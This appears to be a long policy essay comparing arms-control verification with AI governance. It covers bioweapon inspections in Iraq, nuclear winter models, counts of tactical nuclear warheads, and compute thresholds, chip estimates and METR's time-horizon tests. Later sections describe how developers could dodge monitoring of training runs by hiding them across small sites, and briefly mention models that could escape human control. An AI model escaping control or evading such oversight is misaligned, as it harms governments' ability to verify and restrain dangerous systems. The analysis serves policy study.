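Inspectors might have caught the Soviet Union, but the case of Iraq suggests it would have been hard. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors in Iraq had wider powers than any arms control treaty had granted, yet for four years Iraq denied that it had produced biological weapons. The inspectors overcame the denial by tracking a proxy, the nutrient material on which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of it, supposedly for hospitals that needed less than 0.2 tonnes a year, and could not account for 17 tonnes. In July 1995 it admitted producing biological agents. The count succeeded, but in a defeated country that had no right to turn the inspectors away.

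In 1995 the members of the convention began negotiating a protocol on verification. Under the 2001 draft, which ran to some 200 pages, members would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, and inspectors would have visited them and investigated suspected violations. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss determined cheats while exposing the secrets of American drug companies and defence laboratories. Several of its allies thought that imperfect inspections would at least make cheating harder. The talks collapsed, and nobody has revived the protocol.

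The American objection looked more self-interested that September, when The New York Times reported secret American projects that included copying a Soviet germ bomblet and building a small germ plant from commercially available equipment. Officials said the projects were defensive, and they may well have been. To decide that, an inspector would have had to judge their purpose, which the convention depends on and which is the hardest thing to observe.

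### A winter that existed only in models

"Nuclear winter" refers to the cold and darkness that smoke from burning cities might cause after a nuclear war. The idea came partly from astronomy. *Nuclear Winter* (Sagan, 1983), a magazine article for the general public, describes how Sagan's colleagues at NASA applied what they had learned about dust on Mars to volcanic eruptions on Earth. They calculated that temperatures should generally fall by a fraction of a degree after a major eruption, which agreed well with measurements. They then began working with Richard Turco, who studied the effects of nuclear weapons. Their method had passed a test, but only for cooling tens of times smaller than they went on to predict, and for volcanic haze, which mostly reflects sunlight, whereas soot absorbs it.

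Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published *Nuclear winter* in *Science* in December 1983. They found that a war of several thousand megatons could cut daylight to a few per cent of normal and bring land temperatures down to between −15 and −25°C. Even 100 megatons could severely affect the climate if the bombs fell on cities. They called the results "necessarily imprecise".

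The imprecision came from a chain of multiplications. The amount of smoke that matters is roughly

smoke = area burned × fuel per square kilometre × share of the fuel that burns × smoke per tonne burned × share that rain does not wash out

and no one knew any of these factors well. The share of sunlight that gets through is then approximately

light = e^(−τ)

where τ, the optical depth, grows in proportion to the smoke overhead. This ignores scattered light and the angle of the sun. In a report of December 1984, the US National Research Council took 180 million tonnes of smoke as its central case and considered anything from 20 to 650 million plausible. Suppose that 180 million tonnes gives an optical depth of 3. Then:

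- 180 million tonnes lets through e^(−3), or about 5 per cent of the light.
- 20 million tonnes gives an optical depth of 0.33 and lets through about 72 per cent.
- 650 million tonnes gives an optical depth of about 10.8 and lets through about 0.002 per cent.

The same physics therefore allowed for a dim summer or for almost total darkness, and nobody could run the experiment.

A Soviet simulation of the same war was a less independent check than it seemed. In 1983 Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, at the Computing Centre of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, ran a global model that included winds and oceans. They too found that temperatures inside the continents would drop by tens of degrees. Aleksandrov had learned climate modelling partly in the United States, the model descended from an American one, and the two men used much the same smoke figures as the Americans. Their work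 therefore tested what the smoke would do to the weather, but not how much smoke there would be. Their grid was also very coarse, with cells of 12 degrees of latitude by 15 of longitude.

### From winter to autumn and back

The five Americans had used a simple model of a column of air, with no winds or ocean. They warned that heat from the sea would reduce the cooling, especially near coasts. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, published results in *Foreign Affairs* from a model that included winds, oceans, seasons and rain. It showed average July cooling of about 12°C in the northern middle latitudes, and less cooling in winter. They wrote that the chance of the original apocalypse had fallen to a "vanishingly low level", and they thought "nuclear fall" a better name than "nuclear winter".

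A 12-degree drop in July would still ruin most of a harvest, and Thompson and Schneider said the consequences for food could be grave. But newspapers and officials mostly concluded that the danger had shrunk.

The original five did not retreat far. In *Climate and Smoke* (1990), Turco, Toon and colleagues recalled that their first study had projected average cooling of 10 to 25°C on land, and of 30 to 35°C deep inside continents. They described these as first-order estimates. The 1986 average fell within the first range, so the dispute was partly about which number to emphasize.

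A partial test came in 1991, when Iraqi troops set fire to Kuwait's oil wells. Sagan had warned that the smoke might disturb the climate as far away as South Asia. The sky over the Gulf went dark and temperatures there fell by several degrees, but little smoke reached the upper atmosphere, and the disruption in South Asia did not occur. Burning cities, however, might lift smoke higher than burning wells do. In 2007 Stenchikov, by then in the United States, used a modern climate model with Alan Robock and Luke Oman to simulate the effects of 150 million tonnes of smoke. They found a worldwide average cooling of 7 to 8°C that lasted for years. In 2018 scientists at Los Alamos simulated the fires from a smaller war between India and Pakistan, and found that far less soot would reach the upper atmosphere than Robock's group had assumed for such a war. Forty years of computing have improved estimates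 of how the climate would respond to smoke much more than estimates of the smoke itself.

### Did nuclear winter help to cut the arsenals?

The public heard about the theory through Sagan's magazine article and a conference in Washington, almost two months before other scientists could read the paper in *Science*. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a sceptical account, describes this sequence. Soviet scientists joined the conference by satellite link. Sagan (1983) argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the superpowers would have to cut their strategic arsenals to "a small percentage" of their existing size to rule out a climatic catastrophe.

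President Reagan took the idea of nuclear winter seriously enough to raise it in an interview with The New York Times in February 1985. He recalled volcanic eruptions of the previous century that had brought snow in July, and asked what a whole nuclear exchange would do if one volcano could do that. His government did not change its policy in response. In a report to Congress the following month, the Pentagon accepted that nuclear winter might be possible and concluded that it strengthened the case for existing policies, including research on missile defence.

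Mikhail Gorbachev gave the nuclear winter theory more credit. In an interview in 2000 he said that American and Russian models had shown how destructive a nuclear winter would be, and that this knowledge "was a great stimulus to us". Robock often quotes this remark to argue that the theory helped end the arms race. Gorbachev was speaking more than a decade after the event, about decisions he was proud of. Lawrence Badash, a historian of science whose *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009) is the fullest history of the theory, concluded that it had little effect on American weapons policy.

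The dates support Badash on Reagan, who had proposed abolishing a whole class of missiles in 1981 and said in April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In October 1983, three weeks before the Washington conference, he watched a television film about the destruction of a Kansas town and wrote in his diary that it had depressed him. The case of Gorbachev is less clear because he came to power after the theory had spread, but he also had other reasons for restraint, including a failing economy and, from April 1986, the Chernobyl accident.

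The size of the eventual cuts is stronger evidence than the memoirs. If Sagan's threshold had guided the negotiators, they would have aimed to cut the arsenals to a few per cent of their size. START I let the two sides keep more than half of their accountable strategic warheads. The theory may have deepened a fear that both leaders already felt, but it did not give them a number to negotiate towards. Governments facing the risk of an AI catastrophe are in a similar position, because they too know the danger mainly through the judgment of experts who disagree.

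### The announcements of 1991

START I did not cover tactical, or shorter-range, nuclear weapons. Early in the autumn of 1991 the two governments were still arguing about how to negotiate over them. On 27 September President Bush announced on television that the United States would withdraw all its ground-launched short-range weapons from abroad and destroy them. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft in normal circumstances. He had told hardly anyone beforehand, and the State Department joined the planning only at the last moment. According to the National Security Archive (2016), Bush was taking up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier.

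Gorbachev replied on 5 October, eight days later. That November, a secret paper, the Director of Central Intelligence's *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (1991), set out what his reply would mean.

| Soviet tactical warheads for | American estimate | What Gorbachev offered |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range missiles | 2,500–6,000 | Destroy them |
| Artillery | 1,500–3,000 | Destroy them |
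| Nuclear mines | 50–200 | Destroy them |
| Ships and submarines | 1,000–2,000 | Store them centrally, destroy some |
| Naval aircraft | 300–800 | Store them centrally, destroy some |
| Tactical aircraft | 2,000–3,500 | Store them centrally if the United States did the same |
| All | 7,500–15,000 | |

The analysts could count the weapons that might deliver these warheads. They listed about 1,600 short-range missile launchers, 13,200 guns and mortars, and 6,700 air force and air defence aircraft in active units. Almost all of these could also deliver ordinary shells, bombs or missiles, so the analysts could infer very little about the number of nuclear shells from the number of guns. The SALT and START counting rules worked because strategic missiles had no use other than carrying nuclear warheads.

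The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* gives higher estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal, from 12,000 to nearly 21,700 weapons. The highest figure is almost three times the lowest in the table, a wider gap than the one that had stalled the troop talks in Vienna for fifteen years. This gap did not delay the 1991 withdrawals, because nobody had to calculate a cut from these figures.

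The main reason for haste was that the Soviet Union was breaking up. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and American intelligence believed that Soviet tactical warheads were at 146 sites, about two-fifths of them outside Russia. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, mention that an armed opposition movement in Azerbaijan had tried to seize nuclear weapons in the early 1990s. The Americans and the Soviet leadership both feared that someone would succeed. The total number of warheads hardly mattered to that danger, since the theft of even one would have been dangerous enough.

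### How much each side carried out

The American side is fairly clear. In 1992 Bush announced that all ground-launched and naval tactical weapons had returned to American territory (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1992). The Arms Control Association says that the United States destroyed about 2,000 artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, finishing in 2003. But without a treaty text to settle the point, accounts differ on gravity bombs. Sokov and Potter include a cut of about two-thirds in the stock of these bombs among Bush's pledges, while the Arms Control Association says that the initiatives did not cover those in Europe.

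Boris Yeltsin, president of the new Russian state, repeated Gorbachev's pledges in January 1992 and added others, including a promise to halve Russia's stock of tactical weapons for aircraft. The most urgent part of the undertaking was moving the tactical warheads in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine to Russia. All three states promised to do this by 1 July 1992, and all three did so.

It is much harder to establish what happened to the warheads after they reached Russia. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* describes the pledges as politically but not legally binding, and as impossible to verify. Gorbachev had proposed negotiating a binding treaty with verification, but the United States was not ready to do so, and the Soviet Union soon dissolved. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Leaders Approve Ways to Verify Arms Cutbacks*, the two presidents did agree in October 1991 to hold talks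 on how the cuts were going. After 1997 Russia and NATO exchanged some percentages, but the war in Kosovo ended that in 1999.

The two sides also discovered that they had meant different things by "central storage", so each government could truthfully say it had kept its word. The Americans meant depots far from the bases where the missiles, ships and aircraft were, while the Russians meant depots under the Defence Ministry department responsible for nuclear weapons, and some of those depots are at naval bases.

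In 2004 Russia declared that it had reduced the Soviet tactical arsenal by 75 per cent. Without a starting figure, this could mean almost anything:

- From 7,500 warheads, it would leave 1,875.
- From 15,000, it would leave 3,750.
- From 22,000, it would leave 5,500.

Sokov and Potter accept a starting figure of almost 22,000 Soviet tactical warheads and conclude that Russia had about 5,000 left in the early 2000s, most likely including old warheads waiting for dismantlement. They think the two countries together removed at least 25,000 tactical weapons from service, a deeper reduction than any treaty has achieved. That judgment depends on their starting figure, since the lowest American estimate is that the Soviet Union never had more than 7,500. But nobody making a serious estimate denies that Russia destroyed thousands.

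The pledges were easy to disown. Six months after the 75 per cent announcement, Moscow said it no longer considered itself bound and called them a goodwill gesture. In 2018 it described them as still "fully relevant". Reductions seem to have continued in between, so these statements are better evidence of the state of relations than of what was happening to the warheads.

Outsiders still cannot count the remainder. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, put it at about 1,794 but have little confidence in the figure. In March 2026 US Strategic Command published an estimate of "up to 2,000". The two figures are not independent, because Kristensen's group raised its estimate to fit the American one. The group warns that analysts who keep citing each other can create an echo chamber, and that the American military, the source of most of the public figures,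 tends to prefer high estimates.

### What took the place of a count

Nixon and Bush both gave up weapons that their own armed forces hardly wanted. In 1991 the Joint Chiefs of Staff were ready to go further than Bush and scrap every tactical weapon at sea, but civilians in the Pentagon insisted on keeping the cruise missile warheads in storage. With the Warsaw Pact gone, Soviet commanders no longer had to plan offensives into Western Europe. Each government could see that its own warheads were not worth the trouble of keeping without knowing how many the other had.

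Low military value does not explain the speed of the withdrawals. The weapons had been losing their purpose since 1989, but it took the August coup to make both governments act within weeks. The two rivals still did not fully trust each other, and Washington moved partly because it doubted that Moscow could keep control of its weapons. Both governments feared that a third party would get hold of a warhead, and each could reduce that danger by locking up its own weapons, whatever the other did.

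The parts of the bargain that depended on the other side reciprocating fared worse. Gorbachev offered to put warheads for tactical aircraft into storage if the Americans did the same, and to eliminate tactical naval weapons by mutual agreement. The Americans kept their bombs in Europe, and Russia still has tactical warheads for its aircraft and ships. A count matters most for steps like these, which a government will take only if it can tell that its rival has taken them too.

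Later presidents tried to repeat the method. In November 2001 George W. Bush proposed to Vladimir Putin that they cut their strategic arsenals without a formal agreement, as their predecessors had done with tactical weapons. Putin was willing to match the cuts but wanted a treaty, and they signed a very short one in 2002. In 2013 President Obama suggested a joint declaration that would lower New START's ceiling by about a third, and Russia refused to consider it unless missile defence and long-range conventional weapons were also discussed.

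The balance of conventional forces has reversed since 1991. NATO had until then relied on tactical nuclear weapons to make up for a shortage of tanks and men, and Russia now relies on them for a similar reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* reports that Russia has rejected American efforts to negotiate limits on these weapons, which it describes as an offset to the conventional superiority of the United States and NATO.

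## Computing power as a possible count for AI

Computer chips, like the Soviet guns that American analysts counted in 1991, have ordinary uses as well as dangerous ones. A chip can help train a dangerous model, answer customers' questions or choose which video to show next. Even so, computing power ("compute" for short) is the nearest thing AI has to a missile launcher. Developers train the most capable models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, in large buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Daley describes a large training run as a reasonably visible industrial event, which leaves evidence before the model is complete. Satellites cannot photograph a model's other ingredients, data and algorithms.

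### From chips to operations

A satellite can photograph the building but not the work that the chips inside are doing. An outsider who wants to know how large a training run was has to calculate it:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that they achieve in practice, which is well below 100 per cent because they spend much of their time waiting for data. The result is a number of operations, or FLOP. FLOPS means operations per second and measures hardware speed.

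Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at 35 per cent utilisation for 90 days. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run uses about 2.7 × 10^26 operations. Suppose also that a foreign analyst has counted the chips correctly but knows only that utilisation was between 25 and 50 per cent and the run lasted between 60 and 120 days.

- The lowest estimate is 25 per cent for 60 days, or 1.3 × 10^26.
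- The highest is 50 per cent for 120 days, or 5.2 × 10^26.

The highest estimate is four times the lowest. If the analyst is also unsure of the number of chips by a factor of two, the range becomes eightfold. How much this uncertainty matters depends on where the limit is set, as it did with the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. Every estimate in the example is above 10^26, so the analyst can be sure that the run exceeded a limit set there. With 40,000 chips, the same doubts would give a range from 0.5 to 2.1 × 10^26, and the analyst could not tell whether the run had exceeded that limit.

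The parties would also have to agree on what an operation is, because chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, Huawei's Ascend 950 chip performs 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 4-bit numbers and half as many on 8-bit ones. American export officials account for this with a measure called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles.

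### What outsiders know about the leading developers

OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that its computing used 0.2 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains how researchers estimate the number of chips from such figures. They believe the figures cover only the computing equipment, not cooling and other overheads, but are unsure whether the figures include the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers.

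Even a perfect conversion would give OpenAI's total capacity, not the size of any one training run, because the company also uses its chips for experiments and for serving users. The leading developers of closed models, whose parameters are kept private, have published no training-compute figures for their 2026 releases. Poleg, in *Frontier training compute*, charts Epoch's database up to August 2026 and cautions that estimates for recent and undisclosed models are uncertain and may be revised. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced estimates of five leading developers' total computing capacity, not of the computing used in individual training runs.

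Epoch AI has concluded that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. A count of all the chips in a country would therefore be a poor measure of its ability to train the most dangerous models.

### What the legal thresholds trigger

Legislators have been able to use training compute despite these doubts, because developers can get the figure from their own records. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, guard the model against theft and report serious incidents. It may also argue to the Commission that its model does not pose such a risk.

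California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report on each new model and inform the state of critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

The figure of 10^26 comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Gupta and Reddie (2026) point out in *The LLM Mirage*, a critique of compute thresholds, that the order cited the danger of weapons and cyberattacks but applied to developers according to how much computing they had used. No known model had reached 10^26 when Biden signed the order, so the threshold marked the next generation of models rather than a measured level of danger.

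Neither law limits how large a model a developer may train. Crossing the threshold only adds duties, so neither law counts as restraint, but both have given officials practice in using the unit that a treaty would need. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing threshold regime imposes duties based on the compute a developer uses to run a model after training.

### How the proxy drifts

Engineers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had been falling by a factor of about three each year. Other estimates are as high as a factor of 60. The highest ones mostly describe how fast followers match a capability that someone else has demonstrated, which is easier than reaching it first.

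Small differences in the rate matter a great deal because they compound. The table shows what happens over two years to a capability that takes 10^26 operations today. It assumes the same chips, utilisation and 90-day period as the earlier example.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Reduction after two years | Operations then needed | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 10^26 | about 37,000 |
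| 3x | 9x | 1.1 × 10^25 | about 4,100 |
| 6x | 36x | 2.8 × 10^24 | about 1,000 |
| 60x | 3,600x | 2.8 × 10^22 | about 10 |

At 3x a year, the model would still be just above the European threshold after two years. At 6x it would be well below, and a developer could train it on a cluster that many universities could afford. The last row is an extreme case, because nobody knows whether the fastest rates of catching up apply to dangerous capabilities or would last two years.

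Two governments that wanted to lower a limit as training became more efficient would have to agree on how fast efficiency was improving. If one believed 3x a year and the other 6x, their preferred limits would differ by a factor of four after two years. Seismologists eventually settled a similar disagreement, over how much to subtract from Soviet seismic magnitudes, by measuring explosions of known size. Two laboratories could in principle do the same kind of calibration for efficiency, by training models to the same test score and comparing the compute they used. But the comparison would be meaningful only if each used its best methods, which are what laboratories most want to hide. The European Commission can change its threshold without a full vote of Parliament, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes, but changing a treaty limit would need the rival's consent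 each time.

Developers can also add capability without training a larger model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several ways, including letting a model reason for longer before it answers, or having it try many times and keeping the best attempt. Suppose a model succeeds at a task one time in ten, and its user can recognise a success. If the model makes 30 independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9^30, or about 4 per cent, so the user succeeds about 96 per cent of the time with no change in training compute. Negotiators who froze the number of missile launchers in 1972 had the same problem when the number of warheads per launcher grew.

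Developers can use distillation, training a smaller model on the answers of a larger one, to produce similar capability while staying below a compute threshold. Adjusting an existing model for a new purpose typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train it. A larger training run also does not guarantee a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, smaller models of the same period.

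### How many advanced chips China has

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, so US officials need to know how many China has, whether or not they ever negotiate a treaty. Their public estimate for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, was far below other estimates. On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). TrendForce, a market research firm, contrasted this with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei would deliver more than 800,000. In September, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put the year's total at 805,000 in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* and called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark".

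In the missile-gap years the highest estimates came from inside the government. This time the official figure was the low one, and Kessler had reason to prefer it because it suggested his department's controls were working. But he warned the same hearing that China was catching up quickly.

The gap may come partly from what each side counted. Patel and his co-authors at the consultancy SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei got more than 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in violation of American controls. Without that stock, they write, Huawei's output would have been much lower. An official who counted only what Chinese factories could make would reach a smaller number than an analyst who counted everything Huawei shipped. It is unclear from press accounts of Kessler's testimony which he meant.

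In 2026 Epoch AI also estimated Huawei's 2025 output at about 800,000 chips. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Epoch AI bases its Huawei figures on other analysts' estimates. Kristensen's group had the same worry about estimates of Russian tactical warheads.

Epoch expects 1.5 million Huawei chips in 2026, about half of them with a slower kind of memory that is easier to get in China. Patel and colleagues had forecast that Huawei would not make even 1 million without more foreign supplies of the fast kind. Both may be right about the memory shortage, since Huawei partly avoided it by making a different chip. A count of chips is therefore a poor measure of compute. Analysts usually convert each chip into "H100 equivalents" by comparing its speed with that of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Huawei's 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and the 5.9 million that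 Epoch expects Nvidia to sell are equivalent to 23 million.

The most detailed public estimate of the total compute available to Chinese companies is *How Much Compute Does China Have?* from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy.

| Source of compute | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
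| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

ChinaTalk gives the total as a 90 per cent range, which it gets by adding the low ends of its four estimates and then the high ends. That would be right only if all four estimates were too high or too low together. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out and the true range is narrower. But the individual ranges are fragile. ChinaTalk raised its median for chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news that executives at the server maker Supermicro had plotted to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. A separate calculation, based on how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, also came to about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk claims to be right only within an order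 of magnitude.

The Chinese government also publishes figures. Its industry ministry put the country's "intelligent computing power" at 90 exaflops (one exaflops is 10^18 operations a second) at the end of 2024 (Chinese Academy of Engineering, 2025) and at 788 exaflops six months later (Gu, *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*, 2025). New chips could hardly explain a ninefold rise in half a year, so the ministry probably changed the precision at which it counted operations or the set of machines it included. The National Data Administration's figure for the end of 2025 was 1,590 exaflops (CCPIT, *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*, 2026).

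If that last figure refers to 16-bit numbers, on which an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, it equals about 1.6 million H100s. ChinaTalk's three categories of chips inside China add up to 1.8 million. The two totals would then be surprisingly close, given that one comes from a government and the other from foreigners who had to guess at smuggling. If the figure refers to 8-bit numbers, it equals only half as many H100s. A Chinese official could resolve this by saying which format the figure uses. The American and Soviet delegations used their data base for this sort of clarification in 1979.

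### The American rule of November 2026

The chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are the largest and least certain part of the estimate. Some of the uncertainty is about facts that American companies already know. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their compute served customers headquartered in China, and none would answer.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on such rentals, effective three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, whether in one data centre or across several that work together. The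 Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s. At the speed and utilisation assumed above, 750 chips would take about 12 years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule covers computing far below the scale of a frontier training run.

It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts US-based companies that report their shipments. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters are expected to obtain records of how foreign data centres check who owns their customers. If data centres comply, Washington will for the first time have something like a register of the compute Chinese companies rent. But the register will be American, and companies have a reason to stay out of it. Chinese analysts quoted in Global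 Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* expect tighter controls to speed the move to domestic chips, which American exporters don't have to report.

Washington does not publish everything it counts, either. According to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, Kessler told a House committee in July 2026 that only a small number of Nvidia's H200 chips had gone to China and that his bureau had given the committee the details in confidence. Export controls limit a rival's technology, not the exporter's own, so Washington is not restraining itself, and Beijing has no reason to help make the count accurate.

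### Is compute worth limiting?

The case for an agreed limit on compute is mostly practical. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which argues for a way to pause AI development, concedes that compute is an indirect proxy for danger. It recommends compute because officials can measure it objectively, existing laws use it, and officials can act on it before a model exists, whereas they can test a model's capabilities only after it has been built.

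Gupta and Reddie reply that a proxy that is easy to count can be a poor guide to harm. As examples that don't need frontier compute, they describe small models, with only millions of parameters, that the Ukrainian military runs on modest hardware, and a Chinese-origin dataset for training software to find the radars and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. They also argue that American officials never defined the harm their controls were meant to prevent, so the thresholds came to be bargained over in industrial policy. The Commerce Department abandoned Biden's rule on the worldwide spread of chips within months, and in December 2025 the Trump administration approved sales of H200s to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

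These examples are stronger evidence against using compute to measure military AI in general than against using it to measure the few most capable models. Washington and Beijing would be unlikely to give up software that finds ships. Any agreement would more probably cover models that could escape human control or help terrorists make a pathogen. The first developers to build such models are likely to need a great deal of compute, but others may not two years later. The argument about industrial policy is harder to answer, though a precise definition of harm would probably not have saved Biden's rule from a successor who disliked it.

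*The Closing Window* (2026) states that training thresholds work only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Falling compute requirements make both conditions less likely to hold. A compute limit is therefore much better for delaying the first dangerous model, which gives governments time, than for keeping such models rare.

### What monitoring a training run would show

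Daley works through a modest version, in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above an agreed size and let a joint technical body monitor it, but neither would have to stop training. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips, and the joint body would compare these with inventories of chips and other evidence. If they didn't match, it could ask to visit.

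Such a system could show that a declared run took place, roughly how large it was, and how long it lasted. Because both governments would read the same records, these facts would be close to common knowledge. The records would not show what the finished model could do, what its makers intended it for, how efficiently they had trained it, or what capability they added afterwards by letting it think for longer. Daley regards it as conjecture whether engineers can stop a determined state from using such monitoring to spy.

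Reporting would need to be faster for AI than it was for missiles. START I's six-monthly updates were frequent enough because a silo took years to build. The cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier example passes 10^26 operations in 33 days, so a six-monthly report could arrive after the developer had finished the model and copied it elsewhere. By then, as Daley puts it, the regime would be providing information and not a warning. He therefore wants chips to report during training, and a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

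Undeclared runs are the harder problem. A developer that takes a year instead of 90 days needs only about 9,000 chips to reach 10^26 operations, and it could try to spread them over ten sites of 900 each. Training across distant sites is difficult, but engineers are getting better at it. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for the traffic between sites, or leaving the search to intelligence agencies. Governments could also monitor smaller clusters. If they monitored clusters of 900 chips, though, inspectors would have to visit many data centres that have never trained a frontier model, and the owners would want to know what information the inspectors were recording.

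## Tests of what AI systems can do

Monitoring a training run does not show what the finished model can do, so someone has to test it. Most tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks scored the same way for every model. If benchmark scores are to serve in AI agreements as launcher counts did in missile agreements, rival governments will have to interpret them in much the same way. At present, even the people who write the tests often disagree about what a score means.

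### How METR turns test results into hours

The most quoted measure of AI capability is the "time horizon", from METR, a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR's money comes mainly from private philanthropies, and the big AI companies give it computing credits but no cash.

METR wanted to compare models released years apart. This is hard because models soon get nearly everything right on a benchmark, and the harder benchmark that replaces it has a different scale, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. METR therefore graded every task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes half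 the time.

The procedure, which METR describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has four steps:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task.
2. It runs the model six times on each task, checks the runs for cheating and records how often the model succeeded.
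3. It fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. The chance falls as tasks get longer.
4. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k states how steeply success falls. On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Those two figures imply a k of about 0.58, which determines the rest of the curve. The other rows in the table are calculated from it.

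| Chance that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 99% | about 7 seconds |
| 90% | about 7 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 10% | about 200 hours |

The first and last rows lie far outside the range that METR could test, so they are only extrapolations from the curve. Even the two published figures are about eleven times apart, and both are correct. Which one matters depends on the danger. A company that lets a model run its payroll needs a success rate near 99%, while a criminal who can try a hundred times and needs to succeed only once may accept 10%.

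Because the curve is so shallow, a small change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot. If Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 60% of tasks 4 hours 49 minutes long instead of 50%, and k had stayed the same, its horizon would have doubled to more than nine and a half hours.

The horizon measures difficulty, though people often take it for the length of time that a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model also does not have an even chance on every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

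### Where the measure broke down

METR has trouble measuring recent models partly because it lacks human completion times for many long tasks. According to a review on emptysqua.re, METR paid people for speed and set an eight-hour limit, so it often has to guess how long a person would need for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks.

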